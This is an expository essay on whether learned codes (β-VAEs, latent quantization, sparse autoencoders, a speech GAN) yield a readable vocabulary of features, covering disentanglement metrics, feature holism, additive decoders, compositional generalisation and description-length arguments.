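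Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βs²) · E[JᵀJ − (x − D(z))ᵀH],

where J contains the effect of each entry on the output, H describes how those effects change from one code to the next, and s² is the assumed variance of the output. Independent noise means that Σ is zero off the diagonal. An encoder restricted to such noise can satisfy the equation only if the average on the right is also zero off the diagonal, so training favours decoders with that property.

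The equation also suggests that a higher β, which means wider noise, makes the average cover a larger region around each code, so the regions of neighbouring objects overlap more. But the equation constrains only an average, and only where the codes of real objects lie. Allen sees this as a likely reason why VAEs don't disentangle reliably. The mechanism is probably weak in the "VAEs" inside today's image generators, because their penalty is very small.

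Width and height are easy to name, but they don't meet Allen's condition on the size of effects, because widening a tall rectangle adds more pixels than widening a flat one. Features can therefore have nameable meanings without being disentangled by his definition.

### Scoring a code against known factors

When the true factors are known, researchers can score a code by measuring the mutual information between each feature and each factor, which is how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the factor. They divide this by the factor's total uncertainty, so 1 means the feature determines the factor and 0 means it provides no information about it.

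Suppose the width w and height h of a rectangle can each be 1 or 2, and all four rectangles are equally common. The code has the features z₁ = w and z₂ = w + h. If z₂ is 2 or 4, we know both the width and the height. If z₂ is 3, which happens half the time, one is 1 and the other is 2, but we can't tell which. So on average, z₂ removes half the uncertainty about the width and half the uncertainty about the height.

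| Factor | z₁ = w | z₂ = w + h |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1 | 0.5 |
| Height | 0 | 0.5 |

The mutual information gap, or MIG, is the average difference between the highest and second-highest numbers in each factor's row of the table. The difference is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the width and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for the height, so the MIG is 0.5.

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, point out that the MIG measures only compactness, which is whether each factor sits in only one feature. Their own scores, InfoMEC, measure modularity, explicitness and compactness separately. Modularity (InfoM) is whether each feature is about only one factor. To compute it, they divide the highest number in each column by the column's sum, which gives 1 for z₁ and 0.5 for z₂, and average the results to get 0.75. With two factors the lowest possible value is 0.5, so they rescale the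 average to run from 0 to 1, which gives a final score of 0.5. Compactness (InfoC) is computed the same way from the rows. Explicitness (InfoE) measures how well a linear model can predict the factors from all the features together.

| Features in the code | InfoM | InfoE | InfoC | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w, h | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w, w + h | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| w + h, w − h | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
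| w, h, h again | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.5 |

The last code contains the height twice, which halves its MIG, although a reader can still understand every feature. Hsu and colleagues rightly treat compactness as the least important of the three. The code with the sum and the difference scores 0 on modularity, although people can name its features "large around the edge" and "wider than tall". These scores measure agreement with the list of factors that the dataset's makers chose, so a feature that people can name still counts as a failure if it isn't on the list.

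DCI, an older set of scores, measures disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness. In its common non-linear version, researchers train decision trees to predict each factor and count how often the trees split on each feature. A tree that predicts the width from the code (w, w + h) can split on w alone, so the table's 0.5 for w + h and width would become 0. Hsu and colleagues found that the results depend heavily on settings such as the depth of the trees. Still, their rankings of models by InfoM and by DCI's disentanglement score mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.80.

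### What independent noise achieves in practice

Rolínek and colleagues tested their explanation by training a β-VAE whose noise could point in any direction. On dSprites, the version with independent noise scored 0.33 on an adapted MIG, and the version with unrestricted noise scored 0.12, little better than a plain autoencoder at 0.09. They also ran an easier test with only two factors, using a flat square embedded in three dimensions by a linear map. Independent noise scored 0.99, and both alternatives scored 0.71.

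Allen's experiments on dSprites show the same contrast. The MIG broadly rose with β when the noise was independent, but showed no clear trend when the noise was unrestricted. A high β also blurs the copies. Allen largely avoided this by starting training with β = 1 and gradually lowering it to 0.001, which gave sharp copies and good disentanglement.

So the noise does matter, and the 0.12 is hard to explain otherwise. But 0.33 is still far from one nameable factor per feature, even for simple shapes. Rolínek and colleagues also chose β using the disentanglement score, which requires knowing the factors. The factors of MNIST and FashionMNIST aren't known, so they left the β-VAE out of those tests. Someone who wants to discover the vocabulary of a new domain couldn't choose β this way either.

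### Ten values per feature

Hsu and colleagues restrict the code differently, with a method they call latent quantization. Each entry has its own list of 10 permitted values, learned during training, and the model replaces the encoder's number with the nearest one. The code has twice as many entries as the data has factors, so the code for a Shapes3D picture has 12 entries and draws on 120 values in total. A small change to one permitted value moves every code that contains it, whereas the symbols of a VQ-VAE are whole vectors, independent of one another.

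The idea is that heavy reuse makes it harder for the decoder to give a value different meanings in different pictures. If an entry uses its 10 values equally often, each value appears in 48,000 pictures of Shapes3D. The decoder could treat "third value of entry 5" as a red wall in some pictures and a large object in others, but it would need extra rules to tell the two cases apart. Hsu and colleagues discourage such rules with unusually strong weight decay.

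They compared the result's modularity scores with those of earlier methods on four collections: Shapes3D and the harder MPI3D, Falcor3D and Isaac3D. MPI3D consists of photographs of a real robotic apparatus. One of the earlier methods, β-TCVAE, is a variant of β-VAE that more directly penalizes statistical dependence between features.

| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
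| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Latent quantization | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

All these networks copied the pictures almost perfectly, so the gain didn't require worse copies. When Hsu and colleagues changed one entry at a time on Isaac3D, usually one factor, and sometimes two, changed consistently. Without the strong weight decay, the score on Shapes3D fell from 0.95 to 0.69, so the short lists of values account for only part of the improvement.

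The 0.95 on Shapes3D is probably the best result for the view that training can produce nameable features, but Shapes3D is also the collection that suits the method best. The factors of all four collections take a limited number of values, just as the features do, and Hsu and colleagues worry that they have fitted the method to the benchmarks. A factor with more than 10 values also needs more than one entry, so the 15 orientations in Shapes3D need at least two, and no single entry can mean "orientation". The score of 0.61 on real photographs is a better guide to what to expect elsewhere. Hsu and colleagues add that they don't understand why the method works as well as it does.

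### Learning from what changes between two pictures

β-VAEs describe single pictures. Emerson, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement by Prediction*, argue that a description of the factors in a picture isn't enough, because one also wants to know how the code should move when a factor changes. Their Factored-Traversal Twin Autoencoder receives two views and has a component that identifies which factors changed between them. It also learns a table with a vector for every state of every factor. To get from the code of one view to that of the other, the model takes each factor, subtracts the vector for the old state from the vector for the new one, and adds up the differences.

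For a rectangle that grows from 20 by 10 to 23 by 10, a table for width and height would give

[e_w(23) − e_w(20)] + [e_h(10) − e_h(10)].

The second bracket is exactly zero, so a factor that stays the same can't affect the result. The order of the changes doesn't matter, because the model only adds them. These properties hold by design, and the model is trained only to reduce reconstruction error. Emerson and colleagues tested the model on Shapes3D and MPI3D, measuring how well its features match the true factors, how accurate its traversals are, and how well separate changes combine.

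The design guarantees lawful combination within the code, but not that the rows of the table stand for width and height. A table with rows for their sum and difference would also add up correctly. The choice of pictures could rule out this alternative. If many pairs of pictures differ only in width, a table with a row for width can describe each of those changes with one factor, while a table for the sum and difference always needs two. Hsu and colleagues mention such pairs as one known way around the fact that independence alone doesn't determine the factors. But choosing pairs that differ in only one property already gives the network some information about which properties matter.

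Researchers can also test features by swapping them between pictures. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) infers factors from two pictures, replaces one of the first picture's factors with its counterpart from the second, and generates a new picture from the result. If the wall takes on the second picture's colour and everything else stays the same, the feature works as a word for wall colour. This is closer to using a vocabulary than a table of mutual information is, though the paper's test is a visual check.

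### Sparse dictionaries

Six factors are enough for Shapes3D because its makers put in only six. Nobody can list the factors of ordinary text in that way, and the list would presumably be very long. Sparse autoencoders leave room for such a list. In matrix form, their reconstruction is

x ≈ Wz + b,

where the columns of W are the fixed directions, also called atoms, and most entries of z are zero.

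A network could have a reason to store more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement researchers call superposition. For example, it could represent three features in two dimensions using unit vectors d₁, d₂ and d₃ that are 120° apart. When only the first feature is active, the activation vector is d₁. Measuring how far this vector points in each direction gives 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for the other two, and setting the negative readings to zero makes the answer exactly right. When two features are active, both read 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel out and the vector is zero, so the network loses all the information.

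Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. If each one is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in only about 0.03% of cases, so the network can represent a third feature with only rare mistakes. A space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions that are almost at right angles and interfere very little. Because each number in an activation vector mixes many features, it needn't mean anything on its own. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders hope to recover the original directions and find that those do have meanings.

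Reconstruction alone can't recover them. Since d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) produce the same vector, and squared error can't distinguish between them. The earlier sparse autoencoders that Gao and colleagues take as their baseline, a design from Bricken and colleagues (2023), therefore minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths. This L1 penalty is 1 for the first description and 2.5 for the second, so training favours the first, which has only one active atom.

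The penalty removes weak activations, as intended, but it also makes strong ones too small. Suppose the true strength of an atom of length 1 is s and the autoencoder uses a. Minimizing (s − a)² + λa gives a = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 shrinks to 0.9, and a strength of 0.05 becomes zero. Gao and colleagues instead use a rule called TopK, which avoids this shrinkage because the k entries it keeps stay at full strength. With k = 1, only (1, 0, 0) is possible in the example. However, k is the same for every input, regardless of how many features are present.

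### Are the atoms readable?

Nobody has a list of the true features behind real activations, so InfoMEC and DCI don't apply. Gao and colleagues instead collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks about properties they expected a good autoencoder to find, such as sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. Features from sparse autoencoders did better than the individual numbers in the activation vector. In autoencoders for GPT-4, the results also improved throughout training, even though training used no labels. This is good evidence that some nameable properties get their own feature. It is little evidence about the other features, because the test picks only the best one for each task, and an autoencoder with more features has more chances of a match.

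One can also start from the features and look for descriptions, but Gao and colleagues warn that a description can seem more accurate than it is. In their example, a feature from earlier work activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" covers every case in which the feature activates, so its recall is high, but it also covers many cases in which the feature does not activate, so its precision is low. The automatic scoring method in that earlier work still gave the explanation a high score. Gao and colleagues therefore measured both precision and recall, using short word patterns with gaps as explanations. The pattern for one of their features reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another feature, precision was 0.06 and recall 0.05, so the pattern explained almost nothing.

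In GPT-2 small, an early and much smaller language model, such patterns worked best for autoencoders with many features in total and few active at once. Allowing more active features made the patterns worse but, up to a point, improved the results on the 61 tasks. The best settings can therefore depend on whether "readable" means that every atom has a simple description or that every familiar property has an atom. Word patterns are also a crude kind of description, since a feature for irony would fail the test even if people recognized it at once.

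The early work was largely about scale. Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 34 million features, but only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues largely solved this problem of dead features. By 2026, the standard for a good description had become stricter. Liu and colleagues also ask what a feature promotes, which matters more for a generative vocabulary than what activates it. By that standard, a pattern that matches a feature's activations with perfect precision and recall is only half a definition.

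### A speech generator

*Generative Adversarial Phonology* (Beguš, 2020) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) rather than an autoencoder. A generator turns random numbers into sound, and a discriminator learns to tell the results from real recordings, which pushes the generator towards realistic speech. The network has no encoder and is not trained to reproduce particular recordings. But its generator does the same job as a decoder, so one can ask whether its input numbers act as phonetic features.

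Beguš trained a generative network on short stretches of English that began with *p*, *t* or *k* and a vowel, as in "pit", or with an *s* before that sequence, as in "spit". The network generated each output from 100 numbers between −1 and 1. He produced 3,800 outputs and marked by hand which of them contained an *s*; 7.13% did. Using statistical models, he then found that seven of the 100 numbers were most strongly associated with the *s*. When he set those seven to 1 or −1, whichever favoured the *s*, and left the other 93 random, 73 of 100 outputs contained an *s* or a similar sound.

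Gradually moving one of the seven numbers from one extreme to the other weakened the hiss of the *s* until it vanished. In some outputs, the hiss was then replaced by the puff of air that English speakers add to the *p* in "pit" but not in "spit". So the numbers had a graded effect that a phonetician can name, and the generator had learned without labels how the *s* and the puff of air are related.

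The match with phonetic features is still loose. The *s* is spread over seven numbers, and even with all seven at their limits, 27 of 100 outputs lacked it. Beguš calls the cutoff after the seventh "somewhat arbitrary" and expects that other numbers also affect the *s*. For one of the seven, the outputs were hard to classify because they fell between an *s* and a puff of air. A single number could control the *s* almost completely, but only when set far outside the range used in training. Setting it to −25 produced an *s* in 96 of 100 outputs, with the hiss at maximum volume in all of them. The point at which the *s* disappeared also varied between outputs, probably because it depended on the other 99 numbers.

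## The claim that features have meaning only in combination

Beguš suspected a dependence among the numbers in his speech generator, and a holist about features would consider such dependence normal. On this view, an entry of the code has an effect only in combination with the others, so a list that gives each entry its own meaning misdescribes the decoder.

The decoder turns the whole code into an object, and the reconstruction loss doesn't assign any part of that object to entry 5. A latent traversal varies entry 5 while holding the other entries fixed, so it shows what entry 5 does for only one setting of the others. If a code has 12 entries with 10 values each, as latent quantization has for Shapes3D, the other 11 entries have 100 billion possible settings. People look at only a handful of traversals before they name an entry "wall colour", and the name is right only if the entry does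 the same thing at all the other settings. A number that equals the brightness b at even widths and 1 − b at odd widths would look like brightness in every traversal on rectangles of even width, but the name "brightness" would be wrong for half the rectangles.

### Symbols that change with their neighbours

Kaiser and Bengio (2018) encountered this problem with text in *Discrete Autoencoders for Sequence Models*. Their encoder compresses a text into a short sequence of symbols from a list of 65,536, and a language model then writes the text with access to the whole sequence. One version uses one symbol for every 32 characters, and the encoder can use a wide context to choose each symbol.

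To test whether a symbol stands for a fixed phrase, they picked four symbols at random and decoded them into a sentence about goods and agricultural policy. They then replaced the third symbol with a copy of the second. The new sentence also began "All goods are", but it contained "EUR 50.00 per night" twice. The second symbol doesn't stand for that price by itself, because the original code also included it and produced a sentence with no price. When they changed the first symbol as well, the output repeated a different phrase, about suites. They concluded that the meaning of a symbol can depend on the symbols before it.

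In their first two sentences, the second symbol had the same predecessor and only a later symbol changed, so the second symbol's effect seems to depend on what follows it as well as what precedes it. The third sentence is weaker evidence because the code they print for it repeats the fourth symbol instead of the second, so a different phrase is unsurprising. These are only a few samples, but they don't look like the output of a dictionary with one phrase per symbol.

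Kaiser and Bengio then tried an encoder that computes each symbol from eight characters alone. They repeated one symbol after various random openings, and each time the decoder wrote "gallery gallery". Other symbols produced "climate" and "itself". But the decoder could still use context. One symbol produced "countless threat" and then "gas threat", so it seems to mean "threat" preceded by something that the context supplies.

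The simpler code was also less efficient. Kaiser and Bengio measured the share of each code's bits that help the language model predict the text, which was 59% for the first code and 35% for the one without context. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second code has four times as many symbols for the same text. Still, one would expect a code without context to be less efficient, because a symbol read together with its neighbours needn't repeat information they already provide. If so, training that rewards short codes discourages fixed meanings.

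### Genomes and word meanings

The genome is a much larger example. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare it to the code of a VAE, with evolution as the encoder and the development of the embryo as the decoder. They reject the popular idea that the genome is a blueprint, in which each part of the plan corresponds to a part of the organism. Most traits depend on many genetic variants, most variants affect several traits, and the effect of a variant often depends on which others are present. They illustrate this with a 1957 drawing by the biologist Conrad Waddington, which shows development as a ball rolling over a sheet of canvas. Ropes tied to pegs below pull the canvas into valleys. Each peg represents a gene that pulls in several places, and several genes pull at each place, so no valley depends on just one gene.

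Yet breeders can select for one trait without changing the averages of the others. Mitchell and Cheney explain that combinations of variants can act independently even where single variants don't, which they call "emergent modularity". They don't claim that the genome is a VAE, so their comparison can't show how VAEs behave. But it does suggest an answer to the holist, that a direction in the code can have a meaning of its own even when no single entry does. If the rectangles' code consists of w + h and w − h, changing either entry alone changes both the width and the height, but raising both entries by 1 makes the rectangle one pixel wider and leaves its height unchanged.

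Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, defends a different holism. On the view he draws from these models, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words, which the model represents as distances between vectors. Sparse autoencoders seem to undermine this view, because if the vector for "king" is a sum of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", the meaning of "king" may be composed of the meanings of those features.

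Grindrod replies that successful reconstruction doesn't prove this. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten strips. Many strips will be identical, so the same strips can be used to rebuild different words, but the strips have no meanings that could combine into the meaning of a word. Grindrod also gives an example from an SAE for a small language model, which had four noticeably active features for the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One responds to forms of "grow", one to the ending "-ing", one to words that make "me" or "myself" likely, and one to verbs involving the body. The first contributes the most and is close to being the word itself. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean. He adds that sparsity can lead a large SAE to learn "blue square" as one feature instead of using "blue" and "square"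 together, which takes its features further from basic meanings.

He concludes that composing word meanings from features is "not currently plausible". He would place features in the same network of similarities as words, provided one can count them. His conclusion is about what words mean, and it is compatible with each feature always adding the same thing to an activation vector. It also doesn't rule out a readable vocabulary, since "forms of *grow*" and "blue square" are readable entries. But a vocabulary of such entries would be long, because it would need a new entry for each combination.

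### When features add

For a decoder, one can state the dispute exactly. A decoder is additive if its output is a sum of parts that each depend on one feature:

D(z) = D₁(z₁) + D₂(z₂) + … + Dₙ(zₙ).

Changing one feature then has the same effect whatever the others are. For smooth decoders, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, show that this is equivalent to

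∂²D/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0 for all i ≠ j.

The rectangle decoder fails this condition. A rectangle's total brightness is T = whb, so ∂²T/∂w∂h = b. This is never zero, because an extra column adds more brightness to a tall rectangle than to a short one.

Separate meanings can still capture much of what happens. If brightness is fixed at 0.5 and all widths (w) and heights (h) are equally likely, the best additive formula for the total, 16.25w + 16.25h − 528.1, explains 86% of the variance. But it gives a 1 by 1 rectangle a total of about −496 instead of 0.5, so a formula that fits well overall can still give absurd results for particular combinations.

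Whether features interact also depends on how one measures the output. Taking the logarithm of the total brightness T turns a product into a sum, log T = log w + log h + log b. Lachapelle and colleagues point out that their results still hold whenever a known reversible function turns the output into a sum. The logarithm does this for the total brightness but not for the pixels of the image, because black pixels have the value 0, which has no logarithm.

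The decoder of a sparse autoencoder is additive by design, so what each feature contributes to the activation vector doesn't depend on the others. The claim that features have meaning only in combination is therefore false of the decoder. But the network that then uses the vector is not additive. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, p + q − 1), where p and q are the strengths of two features. Either feature at strength 1 has no effect on this unit if the other is absent, but together they give an output of 1. Testing the features one at a time would miss this effect. So we can know exactly what a feature adds to the vector without knowing how it will affect the text.

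The encoder can also introduce interactions between features. The TopK rule keeps only the k strongest features, so a feature of moderate strength can stay active in one text and drop to zero in another where k other features are stronger.

Additivity matters for a generative vocabulary because it guarantees that known parts combine in new ways. With two features, three known outputs determine a fourth:

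D(a′, b′) = D(a′, b) + D(a, b′) − D(a, b).

Lachapelle and colleagues prove a general version, in which each part of the sum may depend on a block of several features that interact freely. Their example is a picture of two balls, where each ball's two coordinates form a block. Under fairly mild conditions on the data, an additive decoder that reconstructs the training pictures perfectly can draw both balls high up at once, even if no training picture shows this. In simulations, a decoder without the additive structure failed to recombine the blocks. The theorem doesn't cover the decoders that researchers typically use for scenes with several objects, because these assign each pixel to an object by comparing all the objects.

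The same equation can fail when features interact. For example, given equally bright images of 20 by 10, 40 by 10 and 20 by 20 rectangles, adding the second and third and subtracting the first gives a 600-pixel L-shape instead of the expected 40 by 20 rectangle. The remaining 200 pixels are missing from the corner.

Some decoders fall between additive ones and those in which everything affects everything. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) characterises functions whose interactions stop at a given order and proves results about generalising to new combinations. Limiting the order can make a decoder much simpler to describe. Five features with 10 values each have 100,000 combinations, but if the features interact only in pairs, ten tables of 100 entries describe the whole decoder.

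### Held-out combinations

One can test a network on combinations of familiar factors that were left out of its training data. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) argued that a model that has learned the factors should be able to recombine them, and scored the model's codes on such combinations. *Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) trained a VAE on images of circles that never appeared in the middle. When the VAE later encoded circles in the middle, their codes fell almost exactly where the pattern of the other codes predicted. But these results concern the encoder, and a generative vocabulary also needs a decoder that can draw the new combinations.

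Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested whether networks could draw combinations of features missing from their training data. They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and a related type on dSprites and Shapes3D. In the easy condition for dSprites, they divided each of the five factors into three ranges, giving 243 combinations, and left one out. In the harder condition, they left out every image with a square in the right half, but the networks still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

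All the models managed the easy condition and failed the harder one, however disentangled their codes were. The less disentangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factors directly, and it failed too. This is the strongest evidence, because no code could separate the factors better. A person could have correctly named that decoder's input "square" for every training picture, but the same input would not have produced a square in the right half of the image.

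In another experiment, the network received two pictures and an instruction. For example, if the instruction was "shape", the network had to give the first picture the shape of the second. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better.

| Left out of training | Disentanglement score | Error in training | Error on what was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination of all factors | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
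| All combinations of certain values of some factors | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| A range of values of one factor | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

The bottom row tests new values instead of new combinations, so even a perfect vocabulary of the old values wouldn't be enough. The middle row is the problem for the view that separate features combine freely. The problem wasn't limited to VAEs. According to *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), Schott and colleagues tested 17 learning approaches in 2021, and generalisation dropped significantly on more realistic data and in harder conditions.

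Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, looked for the cause in a simpler task. A decoder received the coordinates x and y through separate inputs and had to draw one soft spot of light at that position. Training included every x and every y, but no spots in a central region. Given coordinates in that region, the networks drew several spots. Their output was roughly the sum of two responses, one to the correct x with an average of the y values seen in training, and the other to the correct y with an average of the x values. The decoder's layers also gradually mixed the two coordinates, even though they entered separately.

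The arithmetic of the task explains why adding remembered images fails. A soft spot is a vertical stripe multiplied by a horizontal stripe:

e^(−(i − x)²/2s²) · e^(−(j − y)²/2s²),

where i and j are the column and row of a pixel and s is the width of the spot. Adding the stripes gives a cross, while multiplying them leaves only the place where they meet. The logarithm of the product is a sum, and here no pixel is exactly zero, so a decoder built to add logarithms could in principle recombine the positions by design.

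Liang and colleagues found two other remedies. The first was to give each value of x and y its own learned image inside the network and penalize complicated images, which then tended to become stripes. Without the penalties, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on missing ones. The second was to add pictures of single stripes to the training data. When trained on stripes alone, the network drew crosses at positions where it had never seen a combination. After further training on a few spots outside the missing region, it could also draw spots inside it.

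This also reduced the amount of data needed to place 90% of the spots correctly. With spots alone, the amount needed grew roughly with the cube of the image's side length N. With stripes, it grew in proportion to N, at about 2N stripes and 7N spots. Liang and colleagues stress that this is a toy task and don't claim that the remedies work everywhere. But it shows that a decoder can fail to recombine factors because of its training and design, even when the factors combine by a simple rule.

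Some evidence from more complex pictures suggests that structure in the decoder helps. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) compares a decoder whose code is divided into slots, or separate blocks of entries, with one whose code is undivided. After 750 steps of search with each decoder, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations improved significantly more with slots. The two models also used different types of network, so the slots may not account for the whole difference.

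### Context that follows rules

A feature's meaning can vary with context but follow a fixed rule, so that the feature has the same role in producing each output even though its effect differs. A large mouse is smaller than a small elephant, but English speakers learn one rule for every animal, that "large" means large for its kind. The width of a rectangle works the same way. Increasing it by one unit adds a column as tall as the rectangle, and this rule holds for all 64 heights. Kaiser and Bengio's "threat" symbol may be similar, since it seems to contribute a noun while the context determines the word before it.

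*Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives conditions under which such roles carry over to new combinations. It treats a picture as generated by a hierarchy of variables, each of which depends on only some of the others. A model can generate a new combination if, for each variable, the inputs it needs have occurred together in some training example. For instance, a model trained without pictures of peacocks eating rice can draw one if it has learned from pictures of a chicken how a beak and rice interact. The fewer inputs each variable has, the more easily this condition is met. A holist could accept the theorem but reply that in a real decoder every variable depends on nearly all the others, so hardly any new combinations would meet the condition.

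A network can learn the rule for how variables interact. In *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026), each variable has its own vectors, and multiplying a vector of one variable with a vector of another gives the strength of their interaction. The vectors of 100 variables therefore determine all 4,950 pairwise interactions, so these don't have to be listed individually. The experiment set aside 10% of the variables for testing. The network generalized to these only when the total number of variables was large enough. With too few, it learned suitable vectors for the training variables but still failed on the others.

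## How many features a decoder's outputs need

Even if a decoder's features combine by simple rules, its outputs may need far too many features to form a small vocabulary. The length of the code isn't a reliable count of these features, because some entries may have no effect on the output and others may affect it in several ways. Researchers have several other ways to measure the number, and each can give evidence against a small vocabulary.

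### Directions in which the output can change

The Jacobian of a decoder at a code z is a table of how fast each number in the output changes as each entry of the code changes. Its singular values measure how far the output moves for a small step in the code, along perpendicular directions ordered from the largest effect to the smallest. A value of zero means that a small step in that direction does not change the output. The number of values clearly above zero is the number of independent ways the output can vary near that code.

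For the 40 by 10 rectangle from the discussion of VAE noise, one unit of width gave a squared error of 2.5 and one unit of height gave 10, so the output moves by their square roots, about 1.6 and 3.2. One unit of brightness changes 400 pixels by 1 each, which moves the output by 20. These steps affect different pixels, so the singular values are 20, 3.2 and 1.6. If the code had a second entry for width and the decoder averaged the two, a fourth singular value would be zero, because raising one entry and lowering the other by the same amount would not change the output.

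The sizes of the singular values depend on the units. With brightness in percent, the 20 becomes 0.2, so one should first scale each entry by how much it varies across the data. If hundreds of singular values are still large at typical codes, the decoder can't be using only a handful of features. A low count proves much less, because the Jacobian describes only the neighbourhood of one code. For example, the code that lists all 4,096 rectangle shapes in random order and puts the brightness in the decimals has only one singular value everywhere.

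### Entries that carry information

In a VAE, the penalty on an entry measures how much information the entry carries about the object. If the entry's values match the prior across the whole dataset and its noise σ is constant, the average penalty is −ln σ. For σ = 0.01, this is 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits, enough to tell about 100 values apart. One can therefore estimate how many entries carry information by counting those whose average penalty exceeds some small cut-off.

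The result would count against a small vocabulary if the number of informative entries kept rising as the VAE was given more entries. But the count also depends on β, the weight on the penalty for the information that entries carry. With a linear decoder, a VAE uses an entry for a direction only if the variance of the data along it exceeds βs², where s² is the assumed variance of the output. Suppose the data have variances of 10, 1 and 0.1 along three directions and s² is 0.05. Then three entries carry information at β = 1, two at β = 4 and one at β = 40. Since the same data can give different counts, the count means little without the copying error. It probably means least for the "VAEs" in current image generators, whose penalty is so small that nearly every entry would count as informative.

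### The error that remains

A more direct test is to rank the features by how much they reduce the error, keep the first m, and plot the remaining error against m. If a small vocabulary is enough, the curve drops steeply and then stays close to zero. This curve can be compared with one for perpendicular directions chosen at random. If the data have d dimensions, m random directions capture m/d of the variance on average, so 77 directions out of 768 capture about 10%. A learned vocabulary whose curve is no better than this has found no structure. But beating random directions isn't hard, as with the attractors from Stable Diffusion, so principal component analysis is a fairer comparison.

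The curve also depends on the kind of decoder. A linear decoder needs thousands of fixed images to build the rectangles, even though three numbers describe each one. A slow drop in the curve is therefore evidence against a short list of *additive* features, but the outputs could still have a short description of another kind.

In a sparse autoencoder, each object can use a different selection from the list, so the error depends on both the length of the list, n, and the number of active features, k. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for this to their GPT-4 autoencoders:

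L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

L is the share of the variance that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The second term doesn't contain n, so a longer list can't reduce it. Putting numbers into the formula gives these errors:

| Features in the list | 32 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
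| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last row extrapolates well beyond anything Gao and colleagues trained, and the formula holds only when k is small. But including the second term substantially improved the fit. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. Of these, only structure that no list of additive features can capture would weaken the idea of a vocabulary.

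The other rows are evidence against a short list in any case. With 32 active features, making the list 128 times longer, from 131,072 to 16.8 million features, still removes more than a quarter of the error. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need longer lists to reach the same error.

### Choosing from a long list

Even when an object uses only a few features, its description has to specify which ones, and this can take many bits. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to choose k features from a list of n, and the number of bits needed to specify one choice is the base-2 logarithm of that number. Specifying 10 features out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, and specifying 32 out of 16.8 million takes about 650. If each feature's strength takes another 7 bits, the totals are about 148 and 874 bits.

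The lists themselves differ far more in size. If each feature is a direction of 768 numbers at 7 bits each, the list of 1,000 features takes 5.4 million bits and the list of 16.8 million takes 90 billion. The longer list can still give the shorter total description if it is used to describe enough objects, as in Grietzer's break-even argument. But a person who wants to learn the vocabulary has to learn the whole list, even if any one object uses only 32 of its entries.

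### Total description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turn these counts into a way of choosing between sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, who receives the decoder once and then a code for each input. Among autoencoders that reach the same error, they prefer the one with the shortest message. With k active features from a list of n and B bits per strength, a code takes at most about

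k(B + log₂ n) bits.

This is slightly wasteful because it also specifies the order of the features, which doesn't matter. Naming 10 features out of 1,000 this way takes 100 bits instead of 78.

The main example is an existing autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of them active per token. Each active feature takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 bits to identify it, so a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activation values directly takes 768 × 7, or 5,376 bits. The decoder would take about 134 million bits at the same precision, so the total saving exceeds the decoder's size after roughly 34,000 tokens.

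The comparison unfairly favors the sparse code, as Ayonrinde and colleagues partly concede, because the autoencoder keeps only 93% of the variance. A fairer comparison would use a dense code that also keeps 93%. At 7 bits per number, that dense code would take fewer bits than the sparse code if it needed 200 numbers or fewer.

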